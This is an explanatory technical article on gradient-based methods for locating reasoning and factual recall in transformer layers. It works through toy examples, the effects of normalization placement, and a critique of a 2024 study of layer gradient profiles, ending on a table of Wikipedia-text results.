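# Which transformer layers carry reasoning and factual recall, as measured by gradients

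## Layers, gradients and the two kinds of task

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one design but each have their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers have tried to find out whether particular abilities are located in particular groups of layers. They often contrast recalling a stored fact with reasoning through several steps to an answer. One way to look for these abilities is to compare gradients from the first layer to the last. A layer's gradients measure how strongly the model's error would respond to a small change in that layer.

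Researchers want to know which layers carry reasoning and recall mostly for practical reasons. Someone who knew where a model stores a fact could correct it, or erase unwanted knowledge, without retraining the whole model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, treats both as safety applications. Knowing which layers matter for a task could also reduce the computation needed for fine-tuning (further training on new data). If an explanation of a model's behaviour names a layer, other people can check it by interfering with that layer.

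### Inside a layer

Text enters a transformer as a list of vectors, one per token. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own.

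A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream on entry to layer $\ell$, then, in the notation of Barez and colleagues,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

(Real models also rescale the vector before each part, a step called layer normalization, which these formulas leave out.)

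Attention uses four weight matrices, called the query, key, value and output projections. The first three turn each token's vector into a shorter query, key and value vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much weight the first token places on the second. The model adds up the values in those proportions, and the output projection maps the sum back into the residual stream. Each layer runs several of these units, called heads, in parallel. In a prompt about the capital of France, only attention can carry information about "France" to the last token, where the model has to produce "Paris".

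The MLP multiplies a token's vector by one matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities.

### Loss and gradient

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a given answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each correct token:

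$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

A one-token answer with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69; at probability 0.9 the loss is down to 0.105.

A toy model can illustrate the gradient. Its residual stream is a single number that starts at 1. Layer 1 multiplies the stream by a weight $a$ and adds the product back to the stream. Layer 2 does the same with a weight $b$, so the stream ends at $z = (1+a)(1+b)$. The model assigns the right answer a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the stream goes from 1 to 2 to 2.2, which makes $p$ about 0.90 and the loss about 0.105.

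Raising $b$ from 0.10 to 0.11 changes the loss by about −0.002. Dividing that by the change in the weight, 0.01, gives roughly −0.20. The gradient of the loss with respect to $b$ is the value this ratio approaches as the change in $b$ shrinks toward zero. For $a$, the same calculation gives −0.11. A real model has billions of weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation finds all their gradients in one backward pass through the layers. Training then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

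Those two numbers are weight gradients. An activation gradient is the derivative with respect to a value that the model computes along the way on a particular input, such as the 2 that leaves layer 1 in the toy. The two kinds are connected. If a weight matrix $W$ turns an input $u_t$ at token $t$ into an output $v_t = W u_t$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_t}\, u_t^\top .$$

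A weight gradient can be large because the loss is sensitive to the layer's output or because the layer's input is large. In the toy example, layer 2 has the larger gradient because its input is 2, while layer 1's is 1. The loss is about equally sensitive to the outputs of both layers (−0.11 and −0.10).

A weight gradient sums over all the tokens in the text, whereas activation gradients are separate for each token and can single out the word "France" as well as a layer. Integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path from a baseline value to the actual one, build on activation gradients. Weight and activation gradients both shrink as the model's probability for the answer approaches 1. Every gradient in the toy example contains the factor $1-p$, so when that probability is close to 1, the gradients are near zero in every layer, even those the model needs to produce the answer.

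### Three meanings of "important layer"

Layer 2 of the toy model is more important as measured by weight gradient, which is nearly twice as large as layer 1's. Removing the layers gives the opposite order. Removing layer 1 lowers the score to 1.1 and raises the loss by 0.18, while removing layer 2 lowers the score only to 2 and raises the loss by 0.02. The two results are compatible because the gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas removal takes $a$ all the way from 1 to 0 but $b$ only from 0.1 to 0.

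A third meaning of importance is how much a layer changes when training continues. A single step of plain gradient descent changes each layer in proportion to its gradient, so layer 2 would change most. Over thousands of steps the gradients also change, so a layer's total change may not be proportional to its initial gradient.

Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, measured the second and third quantities in real models. Their "necessity" is the rise in loss when the residual stream bypasses a layer, and their "plasticity" is how much fine-tuning changes the layer's weights. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the two rankings ran in opposite directions: bypassing early layers raised the loss most, while fine-tuning changed late layers most. Gradient-based scores are a separate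 measurement, and whether they track either quantity has to be tested by experiment.

Ablation means removing a component from a model. Researchers can set the component's output to zero, which for a whole layer amounts to bypassing it, or replace the output with its average over many inputs. The choice can matter because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. A model may fail simply because it receives a vector unlike any it processed in training.

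Activation patching is more selective than ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations reflect that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and ablation disturbs all of this information. In patching, the researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves an activation, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the saved activation in place of the original and measures how far the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift suggests that the patched component handles the landmark or the fact attached to it.

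Putting an activation from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether the component is necessary for the answer, and the reverse swap tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. If two components can each produce the answer alone, the first test misses both, because disrupting one leaves the answer unchanged. Each swap requires a separate run of the model, so researchers sometimes estimate the effects from gradients instead, a method called attribution patching.

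### One number per layer

A weight gradient is a matrix with as many entries as the weights themselves, so any comparison across layers has to reduce it to a single number. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Two small matrices show the difference:

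$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have Frobenius norm $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. $A$ stretches one direction by 3 and the other by 4, so its nuclear norm is 7. $B$ flattens the plane onto a line, with singular values 5 and 0, so its nuclear norm is 5. For a given Frobenius norm, the nuclear norm is larger when the gradient spreads over many directions. A high nuclear norm can therefore come from a strong gradient or a spread-out one, and it is impossible to tell which from the nuclear norm alone.

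In *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, Li, Li and Zhou (2024) compute the nuclear norm of the gradient at each layer for each of the four attention projections, and plot the values in order of depth. A list of scores like this, one per layer from first to last, is called a layer profile. Their profiles leave out the MLPs, where Barez and colleagues say factual retrieval often happens.

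Researchers commonly use Spearman's rank correlation to compare two profiles in different units, because it depends only on the order of the values. It is 1 when two scores put the layers in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. Suppose four layers have gradient norms of 8, 5, 3 and 1, and removing each one raises the loss by 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. The two orders differ only in the middle two layers, which gives a correlation of 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if the first gradient norm were 800, so a high rank correlation does not mean that one score predicts the size of the other.

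### Recall and reasoning

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) defines recall as retrieving memorized facts and reasoning as performing multi-step inference. The standard example of recall is a prompt that asks for a capital city. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) give Gemma-3-4B-it a few worked examples followed by the word "France", and the model answers "Paris". The answer isn't in the question about France, so it has to come from the weights.

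Many experiments on reasoning use GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve. In one, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. The solution is to halve 48 to get 24 for May, then add the two months to get 72. The question supplies every number, and the model has to combine them. Writing out the steps before the answer, known as chain of thought, can help a great deal. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters to give the final answer directly, it solved 5.2% of the problems, compared with 20.6% with written steps.

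The two kinds of task overlap. In another GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and solving it requires knowing that a dozen is twelve. The overlap is clearer in the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which takes two recalled facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and one inference to join them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this prompt through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model used both the two-step route and a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento".

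Zahedi and colleagues found the same route in Gemma-3-4B-it. Swapping the state at the city's token, in layer 21 of 34, produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 trials. The results for cities elsewhere were less clear. At the last token, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases, as it would if the model had memorized the link from city to capital. But swapping the country redirected 98% of the answers, which is hard to explain by a memorized link alone.

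We also can't tell which kind of task a model is performing from its written reasoning. Zahedi and colleagues also had the model answer 400 questions step by step. For the questions it got right, they decoded its residual stream into words at a point before it had written any reasoning. With the more sensitive of their two decoding methods, the correct answer was already the top word somewhere in the stream for 92% of single-fact questions and 43% of questions that join two facts. For puzzles about putting objects in order, the figure was 5%, lower than the rate for a plausible wrong answer. They did not test whether the model used these early answers.

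## Why gradient size varies with depth whatever the task

A newly initialized model has random weights and no facts or skills, but it already has a layer profile. Its gradients may grow or shrink from the first layer to the last, depending on how the layers are arranged. Training changes this profile but doesn't remove its dependence on the arrangement, so a peak at layer 20 on a set of reasoning problems could have little to do with reasoning. Besides the task, a layer's gradient size depends on the layers after it, its input vectors, and the scale and number of its weights.

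### How the error signal travels back

In a model with $N$ layers, let $f_\ell$ be everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream, attention and MLP together, so that $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$. Because attention mixes tokens, $h$ here is the concatenation of all the tokens' vectors. If the stream entering the layer changes by a small vector $\varepsilon$, the addition passes $\varepsilon$ through unchanged, and the layer's own output changes by about $J_\ell\,\varepsilon$, where the Jacobian $J_\ell$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f_\ell$ with respect to its input. The stream leaving the layer therefore changes by about $(I + J_\ell)\,\varepsilon$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and every later layer multiplies this change by a factor of the same form.

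Backpropagation runs through these factors in reverse. If $g_\ell = \partial L/\partial h_\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream leaving layer $\ell$, then

$$g_\ell = (I+J_{\ell+1})^\top (I+J_{\ell+2})^\top \cdots (I+J_N)^\top g_N .$$

The gradient at layer $\ell$'s output depends on the layers above it. Layer $\ell$'s own Jacobian isn't in the product, so the layer affects this gradient only through the values it passes up.

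With two later layers, the product expands to $I + J_{N-1} + J_N + J_N J_{N-1}$ (before transposing). The $I$ term is the route that skips both layers, and it keeps the gradient from vanishing as it passes back through them. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) compares the stream's gradient on either side of the attention sublayers and finds that its norm usually doesn't change dramatically. But small changes compound. A gain of 3% per layer over the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B-it would make the gradient 2.7 times as large by the time it reached the input.

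A weight gradient also depends on the size of the matrix's input. For a single token, the formula from the previous section reduces to $\partial L/\partial W = \delta\,u^\top$, where $u$ is the matrix's input and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output. The Frobenius norm of this gradient is exactly $\|\delta\|\,\|u\|$. For the matrices whose output is added to the stream (the output projection and the second MLP matrix), $\delta$ is the stream's gradient, provided no normalization comes in between. For the other matrices, $\delta$ is the stream's gradient passed back through the rest of the layer.

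### Four layers in two opposite orders

In a simple example, a model's stream is a single number that starts at 1. Each of the four layers adds $w$ times the stream to the stream, where $w$ is the layer's weight, and so multiplies it by $1+w$. The weights are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the stream goes from 1 to 2, 3, 3.6 and 3.96. For simplicity, the gradients below are of the output itself rather than of a loss.

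| Layer | $w$ | Stream on entry | Signal from later layers | Gradient on $w$ | Fall in output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.32 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.10 | 3.30 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.00 | 3.60 | 0.36 |

The gradient on each weight is the layer's input from the stream multiplied by the signal from later layers. For layer 2, the input is 2 and the signal is $1.2 \times 1.1 = 1.32$, so the gradient is 2.64. The signal column shows the activation gradient at each layer's output. This gradient falls with depth, but the stream grows faster than it falls, so the weight gradients rise. The two kinds of gradient therefore rank the layers in opposite orders, even though all four layers do the same kind of thing.

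Removing a layer sets its $w$ to zero. This does the most damage in layer 1 and the least in layer 4, the reverse of the order of their weight gradients. As in the two-layer toy model, this is because removal lowers layer 1's weight by 1 but layer 4's by only 0.1.

Multiplying each gradient by its weight accounts for the difference. The products are 1.98, 1.32, 0.66 and 0.36, exactly the amounts by which the output falls when each weight is set to zero. They match because the output is linear in each $w$ when the other weights stay fixed, so the slope stays the same as $w$ goes to zero.

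Weight times gradient stops being accurate once more than one weight changes. Removing layers 1 and 2 together has an effect of 2.64, whereas their separate effects add up to 3.30. It also becomes inaccurate when the output feeds into a nonlinear function. Suppose the model turns its output into a probability for the right answer, as the earlier toy model does. Weight times gradient then predicts that removing layer 1 will raise the loss by 0.037, but the true rise is 0.110. The estimate for layer 4 is better (0.0067 against a true 0.0081) because removing that layer is a smaller change.

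Abbes and colleagues derive the equivalent estimate for removing a whole transformer layer. Apart from its sign, it is the dot product of $g_\ell$ with the layer's output $f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$. The error grows with the square of that output's size, so the estimate is least reliable for the layers that add most to the residual stream. Abbes and colleagues also argue that removal is inherently biased towards early layers, because their contributions pass through more later layers and help form the inputs to all of them. This is only a tendency, since the factors $(I+J_j)$ can shrink, rotate or cancel a contribution as well as amplify it.

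### One model with many possible gradients

The scale of the weights can change a gradient without changing the model at all. An attention head forms a weighted average $c$ of the vectors it reads, multiplies it by the value matrix $W_V$, then by the output matrix $W_O$. (Averaging before or after the value matrix gives the same result.) Now multiply one layer's value matrix by 10 and divide its output matrix by 10:

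$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}W_O\right)\left(10\,W_V\right)c = W_O W_V\, c .$$

The head's output is the same for every possible prompt, and so is the model's. (If the value projection has a bias term, that needs multiplying by 10 as well.) For one token, the two weight gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_O} = \delta\,(W_V c)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_V} = (W_O^\top \delta)\, c^\top .$$

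The first contains $W_V$, so it rises tenfold, while the second contains $W_O$ and falls tenfold. Their ratio changes by a factor of 100, although the model behaves exactly as before. The query and key gradients stay the same.

Nuclear norms scale in the same proportion, so Li, Li and Zhou's profiles have the same weakness. Rescaling layer 20 in this way would put a dip in the value profile at that layer and a spike in the output profile. Training may well keep the two matrices at similar scales, but the model's behaviour doesn't fix their ratio, which could differ from layer to layer. Squaring the gradient makes the problem worse. Abbes and colleagues use the mean squared gradient to measure how sharply the loss curves at each layer, but they list its sensitivity to parameter scale as a limitation and treat it only as supporting evidence.

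### Where the model normalizes

The formulas so far leave out layer normalization, which has a large effect on the profile. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector $x$, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. A common variant, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square and doesn't subtract the mean. Doubling $x$ leaves the result the same, so a small change of fixed size has half the effect on a vector twice as long. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) states as a lemma that the Jacobian of the normalization has a norm of order $\sqrt{d}/\|x\|$, where $d$ is the number of entries in $x$.

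Designers have put the normalization in three places. With $F$ for either an attention part or an MLP, they are

$$\text{Post-LN: } \mathrm{LN}(x+F(x)), \qquad \text{Pre-LN: } x+F(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad \text{Peri-LN: } x+\mathrm{LN}\big(F(\mathrm{LN}(x))\big).$$

The original 2017 transformer used Post-LN, which puts normalization on the main path. The backward signal is therefore multiplied by the normalization's Jacobian at every layer, with no path that bypasses it. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) write out this product in *SiameseNorm* and argue that the repeated multiplication makes gradients vanish or explode as depth increases.

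Xiong and colleagues measured gradients at random initialization in a translation model with six encoder and six decoder layers. The gradients of the MLP weights grew towards the output under Post-LN but were almost level under Pre-LN. This matters for reading layer profiles because the Post-LN slope was there before the model had learned anything. The researchers were studying training stability, since Post-LN models needed a "warm-up" in which the learning rate starts tiny and rises. Without it, a German-to-English model scored 8.45 on the BLEU scale of translation quality, compared with about 34 with it.

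Later work found that Pre-LN profiles aren't level either. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) shows why gradients should be larger nearer the input. At initialization, a layer's derivative $J$ averages zero and is roughly independent of the gradient arriving from the layer above. Passing back through the layer multiplies that gradient by $1+J$, and so multiplies its expected square by 1 plus the average of $J^2$. The gradient's variance therefore grows or stays the same at each layer on the way back to the input. *NormFormer* (2021) reports larger gradients in earlier layers under Pre-LN, the opposite of Post-LN, and *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern at initialization in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Xiong and colleagues used a much shallower model and averaged the gradients over batches before taking the norm, which may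 be why their curve looked flat.

Pre-LN also removes the growing inputs that increased the weight gradients in the four-layer example. If each of those layers normalizes its input first, that input becomes 1, because a positive number divided by its own size is 1, and the layer adds just its weight to the stream. With weights of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.36, the stream takes the same values as before, from 1 up to 3.96, but all four weight gradients equal 1 instead of rising from 1.98 to 3.60.

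### The growth of the residual stream

Under Pre-LN, nothing shrinks the stream between layers, so it tends to grow as layers add to it. Xiong and colleagues proved that at initialization the expected squared length of a token's vector grows linearly with depth. Kim and colleagues found that this growth becomes exponential during training. The longer the vector, the smaller the normalization Jacobian. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that normalization evens out the values in the forward pass but leaves a factor of about one over the stream's root mean square in the gradient. As the stream grows, each layer's $J_\ell$ therefore tends to shrink, and $I+J_\ell$ gets closer to $I$.

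Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, turn this into a bound. If $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the stream at layer $\ell$, the derivative of the model's output with respect to its first layer's input has norm at most

$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{N-1}\left(1+\frac{A}{\sigma_\ell}+\frac{B}{\sigma_\ell^2}\right),$$

with constants $A$ and $B$. The proof assumes that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed, which trained models don't satisfy, but the formula gives a feel for the shape. Let $A=1$ and $B=0$, and let $\sigma$ double at each layer starting from 1. The factors are then 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. The first four multiply to 4.2, and all the rest, however many there are, raise the total only to 4.8. Most of the amplification happens in the first few layers, and the signal is nearly level above them.

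Consistent with this, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gate Residuals*, found that trained Pre-LN language models had weak gradients in deep layers and disproportionately large ones in shallow layers. Gradients were much more even in gated models, which blend each layer's output into several parallel streams using learned gates instead of plain addition. At 36 layers, after training on the same text, the Pre-LN model had a validation loss of 2.62 and the best gated model 2.59, so models with very similar overall ability can have quite different gradient profiles. Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, likewise made gradients more uniform across depth in a 48-billion-parameter model by letting layers take a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs.

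A layer can change the stream even when its derivative is the identity. In the normalized four-layer example, every $J_\ell$ is exactly zero, and the layers still take the stream from 1 to 3.96. The Jacobians that Sun and colleagues plot for LLaMA2-7B do approach the identity with depth, but this doesn't by itself support their stronger conclusion that deep Pre-LN layers hardly transform anything.

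Their removal experiments are better evidence. They trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where the normalization went. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any single layer after the first made little difference, while in the Post-LN model the deeper layers were critical. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also finds, in controlled runs at several depths, that the residual stream's variance builds up and that layers in deeper models contribute less. Normalization therefore affects removal profiles too, so they aren't a neutral standard for correcting gradient profiles.

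Whether controlling the growth makes models use their deep layers more is less clear. Sun and colleagues proposed multiplying each normalized vector by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, which improved pre-training in models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applies the same change and finds no discernible increase in the use of later layers on any of its three diagnostics. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that models with this scaling got worse beyond 96 layers.

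Peri-LN normalizes each part's output as well as its input, which limits how much any layer can add. Kim and colleagues found fairly uniform gradients across layers in their Peri-LN model, both at initialization and after training on 30 billion tokens. In their Post-LN model, gradients were smaller in layers closer to the input by the end of training. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use Peri-LN, while Llama 3 uses Pre-LN. If gradient size changes with depth in Llama 3 but not in Gemma 2, the cause could be normalization rather than a difference in where the models store facts.

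### Corrections and what they leave in place

The simplest correction is for the number of parameters. If the entries of a gradient have a typical size $r$, a matrix with $n$ entries has a Frobenius norm of about $r\sqrt{n}$, so the norm should be divided by $\sqrt{n}$. This makes no difference when comparing the same projection across layers of equal shape, but it matters when comparing attention with the MLP, which usually has more weights, or a value matrix with an output matrix in models whose heads share values. For example, if one matrix has four times as many entries as another and the same typical gradient per entry, its norm is twice as large. Dividing both norms by $\sqrt{n}$ makes them equal, while dividing by $n$ would make the larger matrix's norm look half as large as the other's. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ doesn't correct for the signal from later layers, the size of the inputs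 or the scale of the weights.

A second correction rescales the scores within each layer. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, use it in a fine-tuning method that protects the most important 1% of parameters from change, so that learning one task does less damage to another. They score each parameter by a running average of its squared gradient and update the protected set every 500 steps. Ranking all parameters together, they argue, would favour whichever layers happen to have large gradients, a problem they call "gradient scale mismatch". They therefore convert each score $S$ in a layer to

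$$\hat{S} = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are those of the same layer, and only then pick the top 1% across the model.

This normalization raised the average score on five benchmarks, scaled from 0 to 10, from 7.83 to 7.98 for LLaMA-3-8B and from 8.35 to 8.57 for Gemma-2-9B. Giving every layer the same quota of protected parameters resulted in 7.82 on the LLaMA model. Ranking the raw scores across the whole model resulted in 7.71, although as described this looks like the same procedure as the 7.83 version without normalization. If so, differences of about 0.1 may be partly noise. The Gemma result and a similar gain with a protected set that never changes (7.68 to 7.82 on LLaMA) make it more likely that the correction helps, if modestly.

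This normalization makes every layer's top parameter score exactly 1, which removes the comparison between layers that a layer profile needs. The normalized scores also depend heavily on outliers. Suppose one layer has scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another has 1, 2, 3 and 100. After normalization, two parameters in the first layer score above 0.5 but only one in the second does, because the 100 pushes the others towards zero. The value/output problem also remains within each layer. With squared gradients, the tenfold rescaling divides the value scores by 100 and multiplies the output scores by 100, so a different set of parameters would rank highest.

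Multiplying each weight by its gradient cancels that rescaling, because a weight made ten times larger has a gradient ten times smaller. The sum of these products is the same over all the entries of $W_V$ as over all the entries of $W_O$, and it is a first-order estimate of the effect of removing the attention part's contribution. The estimate is subject to the errors seen in the four-layer example, and positive and negative entries can cancel in the sum.

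In Peri-LN models, the sum of weight times gradient over a matrix can fail completely as an estimate of the effect of removing it. Multiplying the output projection by any positive number leaves the loss unchanged, because the normalization that follows divides that number out again. The slope of the loss in that direction must therefore be zero, and this slope equals the sum of weight times gradient over the matrix. The same is true of the second MLP matrix. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that normalization adds to avoid dividing by zero, both sums are zero in every layer, including layers whose removal would ruin the model. Adding up absolute values avoids the zero, but the total no longer estimates the effect of removal.

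The last correction compares two datasets on one model by dividing the gradient norm for reasoning problems by the norm for factual questions at each layer. Factors that belong to the model cancel out. If a value matrix has gradient norms of 6 on reasoning and 2 on recall, the ratio is 3. The tenfold rescaling reduces the norms to 0.6 and 0.2, but the ratio is still 3. Subtracting doesn't work as well, because the rescaling changes the difference from 4 to 0.4. Comparing datasets is also the most direct way to find out how much of a profile comes from the model. On the models researchers have tested this way, the curve largely keeps its shape from one dataset to another.

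The ratio of reasoning gradients to recall gradients can also mislead. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on a one-token recall question and 0.6 on a reasoning question, the factor $1-p$ from the toy model alone makes the reasoning gradients 40 times larger in every layer. Dividing each profile by its own total removes a factor shared by all layers, but not differences caused by the texts themselves. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* reports that larger activations go with stronger local shrinking of the gradient on its way back through attention, so two datasets can produce different profiles because of the tokens they contain. A ratio of 3 at some layer means that the loss is more sensitive to that layer's weights on reasoning problems than on factual questions, but not necessarily that the model needs the layer more for reasoning.

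## Weight gradients on reasoning answers and on encyclopedia text

In 2024, Li and colleagues made what appears to be the first systematic comparison of a model's gradient profiles on different kinds of text. They used five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, plus the developer's instruction-tuned version of each. They sampled 500 examples per task from nine sets of mathematics and commonsense questions and from Wikipedia articles. For each response, they computed the gradients of the four attention projections in every layer and recorded their nuclear norms, without training the models.

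### Three answers to the same question

Most of the questions came with three responses. In one problem from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, a 600-metre train passes a signal post in 40 seconds, and the task is to find how long it takes to cross a 3-kilometre bridge. The bare answer is "(A)". The short reasoning, included in the dataset, takes two lines to calculate a speed of 15 metres per second and a time of 240 seconds, or 4 minutes. The detailed reasoning, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, reaches the same result in four steps with headings, restating the question and spelling out each formula.

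To summarize a profile $s_1, \dots, s_N$ of nuclear norms, Li and colleagues used the mean absolute difference (MAD) between adjacent layers:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} |s_{i+1} - s_i| .$$

A profile of 8, 5, 3 and 1 has steps of 3, 2 and 2, so its MAD is 2.33. The table gives the value-projection results on AQuA for Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba.

| Response | Average tokens | MAD, all layers | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
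|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 3 | 17.32 | 37.29 | 16.12 | 3.94 |
| Short reasoning | 60 | 2.36 | 5.08 | 2.14 | 0.86 |
| Detailed reasoning | 547 | 0.64 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

The overall figure falls 27-fold from bare answers to detailed reasoning, and the figures for the other three projections also fall sharply. Li and colleagues conclude that training on "fast thinking" (bare or short answers) produces larger gradients in early layers and large differences between layers, while training on "slow thinking" (detailed reasoning) produces similar gradients across layers. They interpret these results mainly in terms of training. Large, uneven gradients could make training unstable, and they may also indicate that a response is far from what the model learned in pre-training. Li and colleagues also suggest that gradients might help identify a model's most critical layers, but they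 don't claim to have found where reasoning happens.

The MAD depends on both the shape of a profile and its scale. Multiplying every value in a profile by ten also multiplies the MAD by ten, without changing the shape. On AQuA, the MAD fell 32-fold in the early layers and 12-fold in the last ones. A pure change of scale would have reduced both by the same factor, so the shape did change, but by much less than the overall figures suggest.

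The concentration in early layers also depends on the matrix. With bare answers on GSM8K, the MAD for the value projection is 23.57 in the early layers and 5.20 in the last layers. For the query projection, it is 3.39 in the early layers and 6.73 in the last layers. Using the steepest part of the profile to locate arithmetic would therefore give opposite answers for two matrices in the same attention layers.

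### Wrong answers and shuffled reasoning

Li and colleagues also tested whether gradients differ between right and wrong responses. For bare answers, they shuffled the answers across each dataset so that every question had a wrong one. On AQuA, the shuffling changed the gradient norms by less than 1% for every projection. The value-projection MAD went from 17.32 to 17.49.

A model that can't solve the problem without written steps would produce this result. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's vocabulary scores is the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted at the target token. If the model gives each of the five letters a probability of 0.2, this vector has length $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 4 \times 0.2^2} = 0.89$ whichever letter is the target. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that the models can't connect question to answer unless the reasoning is written out.

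The result was similar on most of the other question sets. On CREAK, where the model judges whether a claim about a person or thing is true, the MAD was 47.98 both with the right answers and with every answer wrong. ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with words as options, was an exception, with the MAD falling from 27.40 to 20.02. The two tests aren't equivalent, because a shuffled letter in AQuA is still one of the options, whereas a shuffled word in ECQA usually isn't. Even so, the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that conflict with a model's knowledge always makes gradients larger.

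For written reasoning, Li and colleagues split the responses into sentences and shuffled the sentences across the dataset. They measured the change at each layer by the relative difference,

$$\mathrm{RD}_i = \frac{s_i^{\text{shuffled}} - s_i^{\text{correct}}}{s_i^{\text{correct}}} .$$

With detailed reasoning, the value-projection gradients were on average 81% larger for shuffled text on AQuA and 47% larger on ECQA. The five layers with the largest differences were nearly always the first five (layers 0 to 4), so the researchers suggested that early layers are more sensitive to irrelevant responses. But on AQuA, the MAD roughly doubled in the early, middle and last layers alike.

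Shuffling also produces very crude errors. Each sentence is intact and often true, but it belongs to another problem. A model could detect the mismatch from the topic or the numbers without following the argument. A solution with a single wrong sign would better test whether gradients respond to faulty reasoning, but Li and colleagues didn't try one.

### Encyclopedia text

To study factual knowledge, Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, divided into popular and unpopular by 2021 page views. They cut the popular articles to about 100, 500 and 1,000 tokens and kept the unpopular ones, which are mostly short, whole where possible. They report that length had little effect on the gradients, that unpopular topics produced larger gradients, and that irrelevant text produced nearly the same curves as the real articles. The value-projection MADs for Qwen2-1.5B in their appendix support the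 finding about popularity better than the other two.

| Article text | Average tokens | MAD, real text | MAD, irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, short | 119 | 1.63 | 2.17 |
| Popular, medium | 499 | 1.08 | 1.54 |
| Popular, long | 976 | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| Unpopular | 98 | 2.41 | 2.78 |

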